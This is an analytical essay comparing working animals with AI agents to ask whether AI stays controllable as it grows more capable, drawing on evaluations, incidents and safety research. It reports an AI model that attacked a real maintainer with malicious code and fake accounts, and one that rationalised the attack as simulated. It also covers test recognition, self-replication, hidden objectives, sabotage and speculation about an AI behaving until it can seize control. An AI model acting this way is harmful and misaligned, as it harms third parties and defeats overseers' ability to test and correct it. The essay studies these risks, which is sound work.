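Animals provide at least some support for most of the premises so far, but very little for the claim that docility lasts as ability grows. The NESS (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella's blog, points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. A Border Collie learns quickly and is still easy to direct, but its shepherd understands far more about their shared work than it does. Comparing clever dogs with dull ones gives almost no evidence about whether an AI would stay docile if it were better than its trainers at judging what they will notice.

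Defenders of the natural-selection comparison expect trouble when an AI gains more options. Early humans had few ways to satisfy their desires, and the ones that worked tended to result in descendants. Technology then gave them many more, including some that satisfied those desires without producing descendants. An AI assistant that can only answer questions also has few options, while one that could take control of money, computers and factories would have many.

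It is hard to test how a system would use that much power without giving it the power. Developers could increase its freedom gradually, but a disloyal system would have good reason to behave until it had enough power to take control. They could also stage a false opportunity to seize control, but a capable system might recognize the test.

Real affection for people might not be enough either. A dog's devotion is safe partly because the dog can't redesign its owner. The LessWrong essay imagines a superintelligence with a dog's psychology, which might decide to replace people with ideal owners who would love it and play with it more than any human could.

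Christiano's case for optimism depends on gradual progress. In the 2022 essay he argues that developers can keep training a system as it improves, and that nothing in current methods requires them to train a weak system and then trust it after an enormous leap in intelligence. In his 2018 comment he says they could also use an AI nearly as capable as the new one to help oversee its training. In effect, the breeders would become more capable along with their animals, which never happened in animal breeding.

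This plan has to work many times in a row. Suppose that each step to a more capable system carries a chance $e$ of losing docility without anyone noticing, and that nobody can recover it afterwards. The chance that docility survives $n$ steps is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of losing docility, the chance that docility lasts through fifty steps is about 61 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 95 per cent. Developers could improve these odds by catching and repairing earlier mistakes. The odds would be worse if an early overseer passed on a blind spot, because every later overseer might then miss the same fault.

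Christiano also gives a reason for doubt that does not apply to the foxes. He says that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to perform well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. Trut's foxes whimpered for attention without working out what she wanted to see. With such an AI, good behaviour would become weaker evidence of docility just as docility became more important.

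The argument therefore depends most on AI staying docile as it becomes more capable, and the evidence on that has to come from AI systems themselves. The most direct test is whether each stronger model accepts correction and shutdown as readily as the one before, including when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Researchers can also train a hidden aim into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. Christiano expects such experiments to teach people a great deal before the stakes become extreme. He also warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving the problem, so they will have no commercial need to wait for the results.

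## Where AI agents differ from working animals

No working animal has ever been more capable than its handler, so dogs and horses can't show whether a more capable agent would stay docile. AI agents also differ from animals in other ways, some of which make AI easier to control.

| Property | Working animals | AI agents in late 2026 | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The handler plans better | Better than experts at some research, worse than professionals at most freelance jobs | Harder |
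| Range of work | One or two jobs | Many kinds of work on a computer | Harder |
| Language | A few commands | Detailed instructions, with reasons | Easier, but not reliable |
| Tests | Can't guess the purpose of a test | Sometimes recognise a test | Harder |
| Reproduction | Months or years | As long as it takes to copy a file | Mostly harder |
| Speed and reach | Tire, and affect what is near them | Don't tire, and can act anywhere online | Harder |
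| Records | Behaviour only | Logs and partly readable internals | Easier |
| Replaying an event | Impossible | Possible from a saved point | Easier |
| Recall | One animal at a time | Every copy that the developer runs | Easier |
| Drives | Inherited hunger and fear | Neither | Mixed |

### Ability compared with the handler's

Working animals have always been better than people at part of the job. A dog smells explosives that its handler can't, and a horse outruns its rider. But the handler does the planning. A collie can gather a flock but can't decide which field the sheep should graze next month. When an animal does something wrong, its handler can usually work out what happened and try to prevent it next time.

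AI models now reason better than experts on some problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, but found the paper impossible to read without an AI model's help. He wrote the day after the release that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs.

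In November, Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used models from the AI company Anthropic to prove a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for mathematics that software can verify. Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to finish it, but people can rely on the proof without reading it because a computer checked it. Mathematics is unusual in having such a checker. No program can confirm that a business plan is honest, so a client who can't follow the AI's reasoning has to trust it or look for indirect evidence.

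AI is less impressive at ordinary paid work, but it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

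In a 2025 CBS interview, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned that AI could outgrow its makers. He compared people to someone raising a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

The tiger cub is a good warning against judging a powerful system by how a weak one behaves, but it doesn't help much in predicting the powerful system's goals. The owner knows how the cub will turn out because people have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen a fully developed AI. Hinton has since suggested that a baby's control over its mother is the one familiar case of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one. But a mother's attachment is largely inherited, and nobody has shown how to build something like it into an AI.

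In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, predicted in "Darwin Among the Machines" that machines would surpass people so far that people would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to look after people well, since people mostly treat useful animals kindly. Boudry and Friederich object that many early predictions of this kind wrongly assumed that evolution always leads to greater intelligence. Butler's optimism is also weak because it depends on people staying useful to the machines. Many of Australia's camel owners, for example, abandoned their animals once they had trucks.

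### One model for many jobs

Most working animals do one or two jobs, which makes them easier to control. An agency that tests an explosives dog on searching and alerting has covered most of what the dog will do at work. Narrow work also limits the harm an animal can do. A bad sheepdog can chase sheep, but it can't tamper with other parts of the business, such as the farm's accounts.

Anthropic reports that in pre-release testing, its newest model helped with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black-hole physics. The company sells the same model as Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos, which approved organisations can use for work in those fields. Like a hobble, Fable's safeguards restrict the model without making it less able.

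General ability also gives an AI agent more ways around an obstacle. With internet access, its options can include using other people's computers, while a sheepdog's are limited to the hillside. Testing an agent on its assigned job is therefore a weaker guide to what it might do than testing a dog on its job.

### Whether explaining the purpose helps

A shepherd can't tell a dog why a sheep has to stay behind, and the Red Army couldn't explain to its tank dogs which side a tank belonged to. An AI agent can understand both explanations. This often makes it much easier to direct, but an incident in July 2026 showed that an agent can understand an explanation and still not act on it.

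The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

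Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulator with no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

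With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 statements, though, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three of 25. With so few replays, the true attack rate with that section could plausibly be between about 3 and 31 per cent.

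So a plain command worked much better than the facts that justified it, as it would with a dog. Unlike a dog, though, the model could say what was wrong with the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a ban would normally come from the user or developer rather than from the model's own notes, so their experiment may underestimate how well bans work.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument for this claim. In one, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument they found supported continuing the task. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it affected what the model concluded, but they lacked the training data to confirm this. They also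 warn that such reasoning could make future models harder to monitor.

Other models had similar problems, though less often. The results give less reason to expect that an AI will respect a rule because it can explain it. They also support one of animal handlers' oldest habits, judging an animal by what it does at work.

### Awareness of being tested

Animals can pick up cues from a test, as Clever Hans did, but they can't work out its purpose. Trut's foxes didn't know she was choosing which of them would breed.

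Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether they would attack people or projects outside the task. The table shows how often each model got as far as trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
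| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's got worse as they became more capable. GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because its stated reasons for stopping were mainly practical obstacles. The newer Claude models mainly gave harm or the limits of the task as their reasons.

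The newer Claude models also recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. AISI's researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

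Even a modest amount of recognition makes a clean record much less informative. If a model recognises a share $a$ of $n$ tests and always behaves well in those, only the others count as evidence. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible therefore rises from about $3/n$ to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

The limit for Opus 5.5's 300 runs is 1 per cent if the model never recognised the test. If it recognised the test in 90 per cent of runs, a figure chosen only for illustration, the limit is 10 per cent. The share of runs in which the subject recognises the test, $a$, is zero for a fox.

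A model can also look worse than it is if it believes that its situation isn't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have in reality. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming that he was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model thinks nothing is real.

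Better tests can solve part of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that no tested model could reliably tell apart from real use. Testers will have to keep improving these scenarios as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

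### Copying, breeding and AI that builds AI

Elephants breed slowly, and their calves are easy to count. A company can copy an AI model as quickly as any other large file and run thousands of copies at once. Copying clearly helps with control in one way, because a developer who manages to train a docile model can reproduce it exactly, whereas elephant handlers had to start again with every new animal.

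Boudry and Friederich's condition for AI "going feral" is that it copies itself without human supervision. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could set up a separate working copy of themselves without human help. Surviving outside a laboratory is much harder. In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, which tests skills such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long, and the researchers did not consider any of the models a credible threat. Models have become far more capable since, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

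Neither experiment found AI systems multiplying outside human control. Copying alone would not set off the natural selection that Boudry and Friederich worry about, because selection needs variation. Most computer viruses spread without evolving, since their copies are identical. An escaped AI could create variation by retraining its copies. Boudry and Friederich point out that it might direct its own evolution, so there would be less reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection favours. Even so, the AI's plans could conflict with people's.

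Control over reproduction can also weaken without any escape, if AI does more of the work of building new AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of that increase, or 40 per cent of current progress.

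These figures are very uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

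Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The estimates are too rough to support a date, but METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

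Boudry and Friederich treat domestication as a matter of degree. Many people consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. AI systems would likewise become less domesticated if they designed the training, ran the tests and graded the results while people only approved the winner. Investigators can look for an escaped copy of an AI system on computers where it shouldn't be, but this gradual loss of control inside a company would look like ordinary progress.

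### Speed and coordination at a distance

A rider can correct a horse in time because the two react at roughly the same speed. An AI agent can take many steps while its user is reading about the first. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that software could check. The work would have taken far longer if a supervisor had needed to approve every step.

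AI agents also don't need to be near each other or the people they affect. Copies of a model can exchange messages across the world in a second. A single agent can seem to be several people. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted, for example, heard from multiple accounts, all run by the same model.

Copies of one model also share its faults, so a fault in a widely used model could affect all its users on the same day. A single noise doesn't make every horse in a country bolt, because horses differ and most are too far away to hear it. The nearest equivalent is probably the horse influenza of 1872, when many horses were vulnerable to the same disease.

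The physical limits on the harm animals can do are therefore a poor guide to AI, but animals' dependence on supplies is a better one. Mongol horses needed grass, and AI agents need chips and electricity, which somebody owns. If a company stops paying for the computers an agent runs on, the agent stops, unless it has found another way to get them.

### Records, replays and recalls

AI agents leave written records, often including the reasoning they wrote out before acting, whereas nobody can look up why a horse bolted or what Hogg's dog did in the dark. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million such records, after Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The company's evaluation partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. A first scan picked out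 9.2 million records with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

These records have weaknesses. An earlier search missed one of the four incidents because it left out some of the relevant transcripts. When Claude is used to check Claude, the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it is reviewing. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and say they couldn't have understood the July incident without it, but they could not independently verify that it was accurate.

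Researchers can partly check a model's account by examining its internals, while horse trainers have no comparable tools. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included examining the network's internal activity and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. The test was limited because it involved only one planted aim.

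Researchers can also return a model to the same moment as many times as they like. A horse that has bolted remembers it, so its trainer can never repeat the event exactly. AISI replayed the July incident 225 times for each of ten models, changing only the information in the summary. The replays show which information changed the models' behaviour, whereas Hogg's story can't show which information changed Sirrah's.

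Successive models may also behave very differently on the same test. In an earlier evaluation, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent, but Opus 4.7 never did. AISI cautions that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected these results. A developer can't rely on a model's ancestry as a breeder relies on an animal's, so every new version has to be tested.

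A developer can also withdraw a bad version from everyone who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days. Australia's feral camels, by contrast, survived a four-year cull. Withdrawing a model is harder once people have become attached to it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August but soon restored it for paying customers who missed it. Public affection protects America's wild horses in a similar way. Developers can't withdraw models that people have downloaded to their own computers.

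### No inherited hunger or fear

Many of the worst failures of working animals, including those of war elephants and tank dogs, came from fear. An AI agent hasn't inherited an instinct to run from loud noises, and it doesn't enter musth. It also has no inherited feeding habits that could displace its training, as happened with the Brelands' pigs.

People also relied on animals' fear and hunger for much of their control over them, using methods from food rewards to the nose ring. An AI agent starts without these motives, so developers have to give it aims through training, and they may give it the wrong ones. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's biased reasoning probably came from a drive to complete its task.

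In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) doubts that capable agents can do without drives. He argues that an agent working alone in a changing world will need curiosity, goals of its own and a sense of self-preservation, and that these will always leave it able to disobey. He concludes that people should expect no better behaviour from general AI than from decent people and trained animals.

Minai is probably right that perfect obedience is unattainable, but it is less clear that agents need a drive for self-preservation. Today's agents do long and varied work without an inherited urge to survive. An agent can protect a computer while a task requires it, and stop when the task ends. People also tolerate a dog's lapses partly because only one dog is involved, so a trained animal's level of obedience is too low a standard for software that runs in millions of copies.

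A frightened horse eventually stops running because it tires or feels safe again. An AI agent whose only aim is to finish a task doesn't tire, so its developers have to give it other reasons to stop, such as a limit on time or spending.
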